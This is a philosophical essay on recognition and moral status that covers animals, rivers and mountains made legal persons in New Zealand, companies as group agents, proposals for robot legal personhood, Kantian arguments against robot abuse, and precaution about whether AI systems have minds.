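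The story of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with a human family in New York, shows the importance of an animal's way of life more clearly. Nim wore clothes and learned more than a hundred signs, and when asked to sort photographs of humans and chimpanzees, he put his own among the humans. As he became larger and more dangerous, his keepers moved him to a cage in Oklahoma, where he signed "out" to people who walked past. In Martindale's view, the researchers had already misrecognized him by imposing a human way of life on a chimpanzee. Caging him was also a betrayal, because he and the people who put him there had cared about each other.

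Misrecognition can harm an animal that knows nothing about it. Nim did not know he was legally property, but that status let his owners sell him to a medical laboratory. Other harms are psychological. Martindale cites research in which abused dogs reportedly showed more fear and aggression towards unfamiliar people, and sought more attention, than a comparison group of 5,239 companion dogs. This suggests abuse has lasting effects, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from being unloved rather than from being hurt.

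A well-known experiment with capuchin monkeys comes closer to misrecognition. A monkey gave a researcher a rock, received a slice of cucumber and ate it. She then saw her neighbour get a grape, a much better reward, for the same task. When she next received cucumber, she refused to eat it, and some monkeys threw it back. Martindale suggests that the monkey felt insulted. Her behaviour also fits a simpler explanation, that cucumber seemed less appealing once there were grapes around.

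If she did feel insulted, she doesn't fit the contrast Ikäheimo draws in *A Vital Human Need* between persons and "mere animals", to which things appear only as desirable or to be avoided. He says he is simplifying and writing as if the differences had no degrees.

Dogs are a problem for Ikäheimo's view even if animals have no sense of fairness. In his sense of love, nobody can love wine, because nothing is good for wine. But many things are good for a dog, and it minds when it doesn't get them. Ikäheimo can reply that persons, presumably unlike dogs, can be concerned with their lives as a whole over time. But newborns can't do this either. The restrictive view can include newborns and exclude dogs only by appealing to newborns' potential, and potential did not explain why the parents of the dying baby should ease her pain.

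Caprioglio Panizza (2022), in *The Reification of Non-Human Animals*, objects to Honneth extending his indirect account of nature to animals, which groups them with plants and lifeless things. She argues that people respond to animals as directly as they do to each other. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that it is hard to imagine a stone having sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes when one looks at a wriggling fly. In her view, people respond to an animal before establishing that it is a subject, and those who eat animals or experiment on them often deny this response.

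She is surely right that a child who comforts a frightened dog needn't be doing it for the owner's sake. But responding directly to something isn't enough to show that it is a subject, because the soldiers in Arizona responded just as directly to a robot that had lost its legs. Caprioglio Panizza is wary of basing subjecthood on a list of verifiable properties, partly because such lists leave out some beings that people value, such as foetuses. Without any such property, though, it is hard to explain why the fly's wriggling should count and the robot's limping shouldn't, whereas Martindale can answer that the fly may be able to feel.

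Neglect is bad for a baby, a resident with dementia and a dog, even though none of them can fully recognize the person who neglects them. Unit 4 can't be harmed this way because it has no experiences or interests. For care and concern, the robot therefore differs from the other three because it has no mind. Its inability to recognize others still matters for respect, since nobody can take its judgements seriously if it has none, but a newborn has none either.

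The strict mutuality requirement and Ikäheimo's theory have separate rows in the table because his definitions of the three attitudes don't require anyone to return them. His verdicts on dementia and on dogs are inferences from those definitions.

| | Infant | Person with advanced dementia | Dog | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has experiences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, by supposition |
| Can recognize others | Not yet | In part, and less as the illness advances | In part: it can care for people and expect care from them | No: at most it adjusts its movements to theirs |
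| Misrecognition can harm it | Yes, now and in its development | Yes, for example by making the person anxious | Yes, whether or not the dog is aware of it | No, though rough handling can damage it |
| Strict mutuality requirement | No recognition | No recognition once understanding has gone | No recognition | No recognition |
| Ikäheimo's theory | Recognition of a potential person | Love and gratitude still fit; respect fits less and less | No recognition as a person, though his definition of love nearly fits | No full recognition |
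| Laitinen's wide account | Recognition of its needs and potential | Recognition as a human person | Recognition as a sentient being | Recognition as useful equipment |

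## Legal recognition of rivers, companies and machines

In most countries a dog is property, just like the robot unit 4, even though only the dog can suffer. The company that built the robot is a legal person, like a newborn baby, even though the company has no feelings. Lawmakers evidently don't assign legal status according to the capacities that make love or respect fitting.

A legal person can hold legal rights and duties in its own name. It can usually own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it can do all this through representatives. If a careless driver injures a baby, the claim for compensation belongs to the baby, but an adult brings it. The money is also the baby's, and the adult has to spend it for her benefit. The holder of a right needn't understand anything, because a representative does the understanding. Different kinds of legal person have different rights. A company,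 for example, can own a house but can't vote or marry.

Legal personhood therefore implies neither consciousness nor moral standing. An official who strikes a dormant company off the register ends a legal person's existence without causing a death. A being can also have moral standing without legal personhood, since slave-owners wronged people whom the law treated largely as property. Lawmakers who grant legal personhood to a thing without a mind need some other reason, and New Zealand's lawmakers have explained theirs in detail for a river and a mountain.

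### The Whanganui River

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* ended a long dispute over the river. Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, had protested since the nineteenth century against the control that the Crown (the state) had assumed over it. Between 1938 and 1962 they fought over the riverbed in a series of courts. English law obliged them to claim title to the bed, although they cared about the river as a whole. Legal personhood let Parliament deal with the whole river, which it named Te Awa Tupua. According to Kelly (2020), it was the first river in the world to become a legal person.

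Two people speak for the river, jointly holding an office called Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, the Crown nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly. Finlayson and Albert (2017) announced in *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* that Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira would be the first to hold the office. The two must act in the river's interests and in accordance with the four values in the Act. These include that the river sustains people physically and spiritually, and that its iwi have an inalienable connection with it and a responsibility to it. They aren't personally liable for what they do in the river's name as long as they act in good faith.

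Parliament gave the river property and legal rights. It owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, which its representatives can't sell or mortgage but can lease for less than 35 years. It also holds a fund for its health and well-being, to which the state contributed $30 million, according to the NZ Herald. Its representatives can take part in planning decisions that affect it and go to court to stop a business from trading under its name without permission.

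The river does not own its water. Someone who wants to take, dam or divert the water doesn't need the consent of the river's representatives, although the planning authority may treat the representatives as an affected party, as it might treat a neighbour. Existing private property rights and permits continued, even though the Crown acknowledged in the same Act that diverting the headwaters for a hydroelectric scheme had distressed Whanganui Iwi. Officials who make decisions under the main planning and conservation laws must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values, but they can still decide in favour of a project that the representatives oppose.

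One provision shows particularly clearly that the representatives act for the river's sake. Under New Zealand's planning law, if a neighbour approves a project in writing, the authority disregards the project's effects on her. But if the river's representatives approve a project, the authority must still take account of every effect on the river. They can consent on the river's behalf, but they can't waive its interests, much as a guardian can't give away a child's inheritance. Those interests go beyond clean water because Parliament defined "health and well-being" to include social, cultural and economic health, so acting for the river's sake already includes acting for the people who live with it.

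### Taranaki Maunga

Eight years later, Parliament did something similar for Taranaki Maunga, the volcano formerly called Mount Egmont ("maunga" means mountain). The bill passed on 30 January 2025 after nine years of negotiations, as 1News reported in *Te Kāhui Tupua* (2025). According to the New Zealand Parliament's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025*, the Crown confiscated 1.2 million acres of Māori land in 1865, including the mountain. In 1978 it returned the mountain to a Māori trust board and immediately took it back as a national park.

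The mountain and its companion peaks now form one legal person, Te Kāhui Tupua. RNZ (2025) noted that it can own property and that representatives can defend it in court. It also noted that this is the third natural feature in the country with such protection, after the Whanganui River and Te Urewera, a former national park. Eight people speak for Te Kāhui Tupua, four chosen by trustees for the eight iwi of Taranaki and four by the Minister of Conservation. They have to seek consensus, but if they can't reach it, three-quarters of those voting can decide.

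The 2025 Act is more explicit than the Whanganui Act about business. The mountain's representatives may set up a company to manage its assets other than the national park land. The mountain would be the sole shareholder, so one legal person without a mind can own another. The company may not distribute its profits or run its affairs for anyone's private gain. The Act also makes the Crown, rather than the mountain, responsible if an old fuel tank contaminates the mountain's land in the national park, and the Crown pays the local property taxes.

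### The river or its people

Writing before the Taranaki Act, Kortetmäki argued that laws like these recognize nature itself, not only the Māori view of it, even though Māori people spoke for nature when they demanded recognition. Some of those who demanded it agree. When the Taranaki bill passed, the Māori party leader Debbie Ngarewa-Packer said the law now acknowledged the mountain as a living "tūpuna", or ancestor (Scoop, *Taranaki Maunga Granted Legal Personhood*). Another speaker quoted there expected the change to encourage non-Māori to see the mountain as one sees a grandparent.

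The wording of the laws supports this answer. In both cases Parliament gave trustees for the iwi a right to make submissions and be heard separately from the body that speaks for the river or the mountain. It would hardly have needed to do so if making the river or the mountain a person were just a way of recognizing the iwi. The iwi and the representatives can also disagree. For example, members of Whanganui Iwi are allowed to collect stones from the riverbed for customary purposes, and the river's representatives might think they were taking too many.

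Kortetmäki goes too far, though, in saying that an entity that is a person is its own master and so cannot be owned. When the Whanganui River became a legal person, private owners kept their parts of its bed, which pass to the river only if the owners agree. Companies are legal persons too, and shareholders own them.

The case for the other answer starts with why the laws were passed. Paul Goldsmith, the minister responsible for the Taranaki bill, presented it as addressing the historical grievances of eight iwi, and mentioned the new legal person as one item in a list of arrangements (*Major Negotiations With Iwi Of Taranaki Conclude*). Ngāti Mutunga's *Te Ture Whakatupua mō Te Kāhui Tupua and Taranaki Maunga* (2025), a guide by one of the eight, also says that the settlement addresses historic injustices and recognizes the mountain's importance to the local Māori people. In both Acts, the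 Crown apologizes to people. In 2017 it acknowledged that its recognition of the river was based on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi. This fits Honneth's view that people recognize nature only by recognizing what it means to other people.

Each answer is right about a different sense of recognition. The river received the legal status, while the iwi received an apology and an acknowledgement that their claims had always been valid. A river cannot accept an apology, and the iwi did not need Parliament to make them legal persons because they could already sue.

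Section 12 of the Whanganui Act is harder to classify. In it, Parliament describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole" with metaphysical as well as physical elements. Parliament can make a river a legal person by declaration, but it can't make a river alive that way. The drafters seem to have seen the difference, because they define the river's status as a "recognition recorded" in section 12 together with a "declaration" of legal personality in section 14. In *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for such settlements, more cautiously describes the legal status as reflecting "the view of the River" as a living whole. According to 1News, members of Parliament unanimously praised the Taranaki bill, though probably not all of them believe mountains are ancestors. They could still accept the iwi's understanding as a valid basis for public decisions,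 which is acknowledgement in Ikäheimo and Laitinen's sense.

Whanganui Iwi might object to the question. Parliament included their saying "I am the River and the River is me" in the Act. Someone who holds this view has no reason to choose between the river and its people. But a planning official may have to choose if the iwi and the river's representatives ever ask her for different things.

### Companies

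The river's representatives look after something that would exist whatever they decided, whereas the decisions of company directors are also the company's decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, and that some of these are persons.

List and Pettit define an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts to change its surroundings when they don't match its goals. Even a simple robot qualifies, so unit 4 probably does too. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also face choices that matter normatively, be able to judge them, and control what it does. List and Pettit think that an organised group can meet these conditions and that its judgements can differ from those of its members.

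This can happen on any committee. Suppose the hospital's three directors agree to withdraw the delivery robots only if the robots are unsafe, nobody can repair them, and the porters could take over their work.

| | Unsafe? | Beyond repair? | Porters could cope? | Withdraw them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
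| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director would keep the robots, but each condition for withdrawing them has majority support. If the board has to act consistently with its votes on the conditions, it must withdraw the robots, even though every director opposes this. The board has no mind beyond those of its directors, but its decision follows from a set of reasons that it accepts as a body and that no single director accepts in full.

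List and Pettit define a person by performance, as an agent that can operate among others who make claims on each other and know what they owe each other. A company does this when it signs a contract, keeps to it, and complains if the other side doesn't. Its lack of feelings doesn't matter on this view. The philosopher Martin Kusch objected in 2014 that it is unclear what respecting such a person would mean, since people buy and sell companies but would call buying and selling human beings slavery. List and Pettit give group persons fewer rights than human beings, but if personhood depends on performance, they need a further reason for the difference.

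In recognition theory, if being a person involves being a fitting object of respect, esteem and love, then something can be a person in some of these dimensions and not in others. A company that forms judgements about what is right and commits itself to them may merit a kind of respect, and it can have particular achievements to esteem. But it has no body and no emotions apart from those of its members, so nobody can love it in Honneth's sense. People can care about a group's goals for their own sake, as a human rights worker may care about the survival of a minority's culture, but if she worries about anyone's happiness, it is the members'. This explains why selling a company need not be cruel even if breaking a promise to it is unfair.

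Ikäheimo is more sceptical. He has suggested that groups entirely lack the psychological capacities of persons, and that recognizing them in law is a fiction we might do better without. He gave no detailed argument that groups can't judge, and the example of the board makes his claim less obvious than it sounds. But the fact that courts hold companies responsible doesn't show that companies are moral agents. The Whanganui River also has "duties, and liabilities" in law, and nobody thinks it deliberates. A company that exists only as an entry in a register, with no staff and nothing to decide, has the same legal status as one with a thoughtful board. Whether a group merits respect depends on how it reaches its decisions, and its legal status is poor evidence of that.

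### Electronic persons

In February 2017, a month before the Whanganui Act, the European Parliament adopted a resolution called *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea came from a practical worry that someone hurt by a robot that learns from experience may be unable to prove that its maker, owner or programmer did anything wrong.

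More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They argued that a status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, such as a right to dignity. They also thought that a status modelled on that of companies would not work, because companies have people who represent and direct them. Neither argument is decisive, because a legislature can grant a few rights without the rest, as it does with companies, and can appoint people to represent a robot, as New Zealand's did for a river.

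A better objection is that a robot has no money unless somebody provides it. If unit 4 were liable for crushing a porter's foot and had only a small fund, the porter might not receive full compensation, and the manufacturer would have less reason to build safer robots. If the manufacturer had to top up the fund until it covered every claim, compulsory insurance would achieve the same thing without creating a new kind of legal person. The Taranaki Act avoids this problem by leaving most of the costs of the mountain's land with the Crown.

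The European Commission never proposed the new status. An expert group it set up concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality for liability purposes. In an October 2020 resolution on AI liability, the European Parliament itself described AI systems as having neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Idaho's legislature ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence in 2022, and North Dakota's did so in 2023. In 2024 Utah's legislature barred public bodies from recognizing legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants or animals. Under that law, neither unit 4 nor a river like the Whanganui could be recognized as a legal person. The list does not include companies, so Utah's legislators can hardly have thought that only beings with minds should be legal persons.

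A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can deny machines a legal status, but it can't settle by vote whether a machine can feel, just as it can't settle whether a river is alive. The ban doesn't need the declaration either, because legislators can refuse to make machines legal persons without taking a view on sentience. They took no such view when they made companies legal persons.

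They do need a view about what the status would achieve. Making unit 4 a legal person doesn't imply that the robot has motives, so a legislature that did this would not be making the same mistake as a nurse who is grateful to it. But it would be making a different mistake if the status left injured porters worse off, or if insurance would have served them equally well. Similarly, someone can support the Whanganui Act because it repairs an injustice or protects the water, whether or not she also thinks that an ecosystem has value for its own sake.

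What a thing is still limits the purposes its legal status can serve. Guardians can protect a river's health only because its condition can get better or worse. A fine can change how a company behaves if its directors respond to the loss. Fining unit 4 would not change how it drives unless the fine affected someone who could reprogram it.

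## Whether thin recognition gives moral reasons of its own

When the New Zealand Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, it gave officials a new reason to consider the river. A sceptic might say that the reason was new only in law, because people and animals had always depended on the river and officials already had moral reasons to look after it. On this view, the new status at most made those reasons harder to ignore. The same doubt arises for every thin sense of recognition, since recognizing a thing that has no mind might only make someone notice moral reasons that already existed, rather than give her new ones.

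### The sceptical argument

The doubt amounts to a short argument:

1. A thing without a mind either has some feature that calls for a response, or it has none.
2. If it has such a feature, the feature gives people their reason, whether or not anyone recognizes the thing.
3. If it has no such feature, recognizing it is only identifying it, and identification gives nobody a moral reason.
4. So thin recognition never gives anyone a moral reason of its own.

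Step 2 is easy to believe. Suppose a pipe is leaking onto a still life in a museum's basement, and nobody on the staff knows the painting is there. The staff have a reason to move it although none of them recognizes it in any sense. When a guard finds it, she becomes able to act on that reason, and people can blame her if she walks away, but the reason already existed because the painting was valuable and the pipe was leaking on it. Adequate regard fits this pattern, since it is a response to features a thing already has. People also have reason to pay attention to a painting, and so to recognize it, but recognition is then something the reason supports rather than its source.

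The same reasoning has less force against the recognition of persons, because a person, unlike the painting, needs recognition itself, and that need is one of her features.

Whether step 1 is as obvious as it looks depends on what counts as a feature. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, contrasts the common view that beings matter morally because of what they are in themselves with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view that they matter because of their relationships. If only a thing's own properties counted, the argument would overlook an ordinary watch that matters because a friend wore it. The sceptic does better to include relations. But step 2 is about reasons that exist whether or not anyone recognizes the thing, so features must exist before the recognition and can't include having been recognized.

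Step 3 would then have to cover all the remaining cases, which it can't. People can do more with an unremarkable object than identify it. For example, two farmers who keep arguing about where their fields meet might agree that a particular stone marks the boundary.

### Agreements, promises and laws

Before they agreed, either farmer could have rolled the stone into the ditch. Now each has a reason to leave it where it is, although only its status has changed. This is a small example of institutional recognition, which is common. Flattery uses "rights" for any protection or assurance that a community gives, including a tenant's right to a parking space and a graduate's right to wear a doctoral gown. Other people have a reason to keep out of the parking space only after the landlord has allocated it.

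The sceptic can reply that the farmers already had a reason to keep their agreements, and that the stone only gave that reason something new to apply to. A shopkeeper who raises the price of milk also gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, but nobody would say she has created a moral reason. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the price affects the customers' budgets whatever the shopkeeper intends, whereas the farmers create a duty by meaning to create one, and can cancel it in the same way. Keeping step 3 by denying that the farmers make a reason would mean denying that promises make reasons too, which is hard to accept.

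The example still gives the stone very little. Each farmer owes the duty to his neighbour, who can release him from it. The stone can't accept a promise or release anyone from one. And if the two farmers agree that the stone entitles them to a strip of a third farmer's land, their agreement gives that farmer no reason to keep off it.

The sceptic's conclusion is too strong, because thin recognition can give people a moral reason of its own when those entitled to do so confer a status or bind themselves. It is more defensible to conclude that people owe the resulting duties to one another, not to the thing. Legal persons are only a partial exception. The law can name a river as the holder of a right, but a citizen's moral reason to obey that law presumably comes from what she owes other citizens, unless the river also matters for its own sake.

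### Meanings that things owe to people

A thing can also matter to people who have never made any agreement about it. Honneth (2006) revives the term "reification", which the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács used for a habit of seeing everything, including other people and one's own mind, as thing-like. Honneth redefines it as forgetting recognition. He argues that people come to know each other only because they are already emotionally engaged, and that they reify others when they lose sight of this. One of his examples is a tennis player so intent on winning that she forgets her opponent is her best friend, for whose sake she took up the game.

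This idea is hard to extend to nature because much of Honneth's evidence concerns relations between people. He thinks engaged dealings with animals, plants and even things may be ethically desirable, but he doesn't see how anyone could now prove that a society that treats nature as a mere instrument violates a precondition of its own practices. He therefore takes what he calls a detour, borrowed from the philosopher Theodor Adorno. A small child learns about objects by adopting the perspective of someone she loves. If her father always handles an old violin gently, she comes to see it as something to be gentle with, and this becomes part of what the violin means to her. Adults' surroundings are full of such meanings. Recognizing other people includes respecting what things mean to them, so people can recognize the things too, but only in a "borrowed" sense.

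This describes much of ordinary life. A removal man who throws a worn-out toy rabbit into a skip does far more to the child who sleeps with it than to the rabbit. But the case fits step 2 of the sceptical argument. The rabbit meant something to the child before the removal man noticed, and he has a reason to be careful with it because he owes the child consideration. Full recognition of the child is what matters morally, and his recognition of the rabbit follows from it.

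Honneth asks people to notice what things mean to others, but noticing this doesn't settle what they should do. Some residents of a town may see a statue as a monument to its founder, while others see a man who sold their ancestors. A mayor who understands both groups still has to decide whether to take it down. A developer may know exactly what a hill means to the villagers and flatten it anyway, and it would be odd to call his fault a lack of attention. Honneth considers a more demanding principle, that recognizing other people's individuality requires perceiving objects in all the aspects those people attach to them. He says this goes well beyond what he needs, and ends by calling his suggestions about nature vague.

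He also denies that reification breaches moral principles, because it is a habit that one can't trace to anyone's guilt. Caprioglio Panizza thinks this defines morality too narrowly. She follows the philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom a person's moral quality depends on what they habitually attend to as well as what they choose to do. On this view, a removal man who never wonders what people's belongings mean to them has a moral fault even if he breaks nothing, though the fault is in how he regards people.

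The indirect account fails for animals, because their pain gives people a reason to help them even if they mean nothing to anyone. The account seems right that nobody has to do anything about a stone that means nothing to anyone. The hard cases are things that feel nothing but may have value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude.

### The integrity of an ecosystem

Schlosberg thinks ecosystems are such things because of their integrity, which includes a capacity to correct themselves. A forest that loses trees in a storm fills the gap over decades. If a company clears the forest and plants soya, the land may lose the capacity to become that kind of forest again. Schlosberg looks for misrecognition in institutions and customs that treat nature as raw material, so he doesn't need to suppose the forest feels slighted.

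One objection is that integrity may not be good for anyone. The forest has no feelings about whether the gap closes. Birds that nest in the canopy may be better off when it does, but deer that graze in the clearing may be worse off, so the forest's integrity isn't the same as the interests of the animals in it. If nobody benefits from integrity itself, it is unclear why losing it should be a harm and not just a change.

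Another difficulty is that some things people want to get rid of also regulate themselves. A lake that fertiliser has filled with algae can be very stable, because the murky water keeps light from the plants that would help clear it. It may turn murky again after volunteers spend a summer cleaning it. If self-correction deserved respect wherever it occurred, the volunteers ought to stop. Schlosberg could answer that the fertiliser had already destroyed the integrity of an earlier, clearer lake. But the murky lake regulates itself too, so he would have to explain why the clear one matters more, perhaps because more kinds of animals and plants lived in it. That may be a good answer, but it relies on something other than self-correction.

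Machines raise a similar problem. Engineers might build a fleet of delivery robots that charge, inspect and repair one another without human help. Few people would think this self-maintenance alone made it wrong to switch the fleet off. A defender of integrity can exclude the robots by restricting the principle to living systems, but must then explain why life matters in things that feel nothing.

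Mordacci bases respect for nature on its power. He defines respect as the practical recognition of a power that is at least partly independent, and in his view living beings and natural entities have such powers, as persons do. He hopes this definition avoids the paradox that a principle requiring people to respect everything might no longer guide their actions. The definition fits a sailor's respect for a storm. But the storm's power gives the sailor a reason to protect himself, whereas things that need protection from people often have little power to resist them, such as a patch of moss that dies under one boot.

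The best defence of Schlosberg is probably to accept that integrity isn't good for the ecosystem. A still life is valuable although nothing is good or bad for it, and a forest that took thousands of years to form may be valuable in the same way. People would then have a reason not to destroy the forest even if nobody would miss it, though destroying it wouldn't wrong the forest. The sceptic can accept all of this, because step 2 allows a mindless thing to have features that give people reasons, and the forest's integrity or complexity would be one of them. Schlosberg's view challenges anyone who thinks that only minds matter, but it doesn't show that recognizing a forest adds a reason to those the forest already gives.

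### From Kant's dog to robots

Cappuccio and colleagues argue for treating robots well because of how abuse affects the abuser. Immanuel Kant had earlier made a similar argument about animals. Kant held that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have dignity, and that someone's duty to another is "moral constraint by that subject's will". A dog has no will of this kind. In a passage that Flattery quotes, Kant says that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work doesn't fail in any duty to the dog. But Kant adds that the man damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard toward other people.

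As Mordacci reports, Kant returned to the point in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He argued that cruelty dulls people's sympathy with animals' suffering, which weakens a disposition that helps them treat other people well. He opposed painful experiments that serve only speculation, and thought people should show gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if it were a member of the household. Since he thought people have duties only to human beings, an owner who neglects the old horse fails in a duty to himself. These duties are all indirect, but they don't all have the same basis. Kant also calls tormenting animals "demeaning to ourselves", which it might be even if the tormentor never hurt a human being.

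Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to the laws against animal abuse. Selinger, in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, credits her with clarifying how easily people become attached to robots with even basic lifelike features. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports a talk in which Darling quoted Kant, noted that some states investigate a household for child abuse after a report of animal abuse there, and wondered whether robot abuse might also be a sign of deeper problems.

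Flattery calls Darling the best-known defender of extending Kant's argument about animals to robots. In Flattery's account of the original argument, regularly treating animals badly makes people more likely to treat humans badly. People ought to avoid anything that has this effect, so on this argument they ought to avoid treating animals badly. The version for robots applies to machines that look and act like humans or animals, so it probably doesn't cover factory robots or washing machines. Flattery calls the resulting protections "indirect rights" because the reason for granting them is the moral status of humans.

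The argument for robots needs an empirical premise, that mistreating lifelike robots makes people more likely to mistreat other people. The child-abuse investigations don't support this premise, because a correlation is enough to justify them. If violent people tend to hurt both dogs and children, an injured dog is a good reason to check on the children, even if stopping a man from hurting the dog would do nothing to protect them. A law that bans robot abuse to protect people has to assume that the abuse causes harm to people. Mordacci says that even for animals, the claim that cruelty spreads to humans is "far from being empirically demonstrated". Sweeney critically examines the Kantian argument and other arguments for restricting violence towards robots because it might indirectly harm society.

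Kant granted that dogs suffer, and he thought that cruelty dulls people's sympathy with that suffering. But a man who kicks a robot may know that it feels nothing, so there is no suffering for him to ignore. He might still get used to overriding his sympathy, or he might just get better at telling pain from an imitation of it. Only experiments could show which is more likely, and in her talk Darling called for more experimental work on how people bond with robots.

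Flattery points out that anyone who accepts the argument has some reason not to build robots that would need protection. Building them would bring the burden of protecting them.

### A hammer, a watch, a companion robot and a marsh

Someone who leaves her own hammer out in the rain has been careless, but she normally hasn't failed in a duty to anyone. If she borrowed the hammer, she owes it to the lender to bring it inside. She recognizes it as a hammer in both cases, so that recognition can't explain the difference.

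Suppose the same woman has the watch of a friend who has died. It no longer runs and would sell for very little. If she promised her friend that she would pass it on to his son, she has a duty to the son, and perhaps also to the friend, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe the dead anything. If she made no promise and he had no family, it is hard to name anyone she would wrong by selling it. She would still have a reason to keep it, because the friendship gave the watch a meaning that an identical watch would lack. Even plain identification matters, because if a jeweller returned the wrong watch after a repair, she would be looking after something her friend never wore.

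Recognition also makes a difference of its own in this case. She could have kept his scarf or his chess set, but by choosing the watch as her memento, she made it the thing to look after, much as the farmers made a stone into a boundary mark. Unlike the farmers, she has no neighbour who can hold her to her choice. She can change her mind and keep the scarf instead, so it would be an exaggeration to say she has a duty to keep the watch.

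The companion robot could be Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to touch. Suppose a visitor to a care home smashes a resident's Paro in front of her. He wrongs her in two ways, by destroying her property and by destroying something she was fond of. Zuckerman reports that Darling asked in her talk whether mistreating a robot is a form of abuse when someone cares about it and may not be able to tell it from a living creature. If the resident believes the seal is alive, she thinks she is watching it being killed. The visitor's conduct is then much worse, although he has done nothing worse to the robot.

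If he buys his own Paro and smashes it alone in his garage, he wrongs no resident. Whether he breaks a duty then depends on whether doing this makes him more likely to hurt people or is demeaning in itself, as Kant thought tormenting animals was. The second possibility is hard to assess without knowing what he thinks he is doing. A man who enjoys imagining that the seal is in pain is in a different position from an engineer testing its casing, even though both destroy it.

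A company that drains a marsh may wrong the people who fish there and the animals that suffer as the water disappears. If the marsh is also valuable in itself, the company has a further reason to leave it alone, though it doesn't owe this to anyone. That reason can be weighty, and many people would call it a duty. They needn't be mistaken, as long as they don't conclude that the duty must be owed to somebody. The reason comes from the marsh's features, and recognizing the marsh is a way of responding to them. If the legislature makes the marsh a legal person, the company's directors gain another reason, which does come from recognition because it depends on a status that the legislature could have withheld.

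### AI systems that may have minds

These results assume that the thing has no mind, but with some AI systems nobody can be sure of that. Flattery notes that optimists and pessimists about machine sentience can agree that a sentient robot would have a claim to rights. They disagree about whether a robot could be sentient, and he doesn't expect them to settle this soon. *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) emphasises the difference between sentience and consciousness, and bases moral status on interests. The difference matters because a system might be conscious without any of its experiences being pleasant or unpleasant. Such a system would have a mind of some kind but might have no interests to protect.

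*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* bases its defence on the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Being made of silicon doesn't seem to be one. The principle doesn't settle which present systems have the relevant features, so people have to decide how to treat those systems without knowing.

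People often have to act under that kind of uncertainty. If a foreman hears knocking inside a building he is about to demolish, he should stop because somebody might be inside, not out of consideration for the building. If a search showed that the building was empty, he would no longer have that reason. Precaution about AI systems works in the same way. If there is a real chance that a system can suffer, people have a reason to avoid treating it in ways that might hurt it, especially when this requires little sacrifice. The reason gets stronger if the chance is higher or the possible suffering is worse, and it would disappear if they could rule out that the system has a mind.

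For this reason, precaution is not a case of thin recognition, which is by definition recognition that a thing can receive without having a mind. Reasons based on thin recognition don't weaken when people become more confident that a thing is mindless. The boundary stone, for example, gives the farmers as much reason as before if they become more certain that it feels nothing.

The same decision can rest on both kinds of reason. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, the learned numerical values that define each model. One reason was that some users value particular models. Another, more speculative, was that the models themselves might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. If researchers proved that the models had no such preferences or experiences, the company would lose the second reason but keep the first,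 which resembles the reason not to throw away a child's toy rabbit.

This also affects what counts as evidence. Giving a chatbot a more plaintive voice might strengthen a company's indirect duties, because more people would be upset if the company withdrew it, but it would not strengthen the case for precaution. Written pleas are also weak evidence. Nyholm and colleagues describe large language models as producing the words they calculate are most likely to come next, based on a huge amount of human language. Such a model could write "I am afraid" because frightened people have written such things.

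Someone might also be cautious because she isn't sure that a thing needs a mind to matter for its own sake. Her doubt would be about ethics rather than about the machine, so her caution could extend to things that certainly have no minds. But it wouldn't single out AI systems. If it gave her a reason to hesitate before deleting a chatbot, it might also give her a reason to hesitate before scrapping unit 4.

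## Experiments and interviews on how people treat robots

Researchers can study whether people hesitate to scrap a robot without settling whether they have a reason to. Some have interviewed soldiers who work with robots every day, and others have put volunteers in front of robots that plead. The indirect-duty argument depends on whether people's treatment of machines changes how they treat each other, and there is much less evidence on that.

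### Bomb-disposal teams

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about their work and the remote-controlled robots they use. They overwhelmingly described the robots as tools, but some also talked about them in ways people don't usually talk about tools. An Army sergeant called Brady named his robot Elly and coaxed her along while he worked the controls. Jed, from the Navy, remembered being angry when a bomb destroyed his robot, then melancholy, then glad that it was the robot and not one of the team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, from the Air Force, also felt a loss, but much less than he would feel if a friend got hurt.

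Much of this talk was joking. One crew slept in their truck with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle at night. When a friend of Ben's lost a robot to a bomb, someone put up a sign outside the base the next day to ask him why he had killed it. A joke like that works only if everyone knows that robots can't be murdered. In a later book, Carpenter reports that the participants themselves attributed such talk to humour, boredom, loneliness and the dynamics of small teams, among other things.

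They also described the robot as an extension of themselves, which is even further from recognition. A soldier who thinks of the robot as "an extension of my hands", as one did, isn't regarding it as someone else. Some operators claimed they could tell which colleague was driving a robot from the way it moved. If so, they were recognizing the colleague by his driving style.

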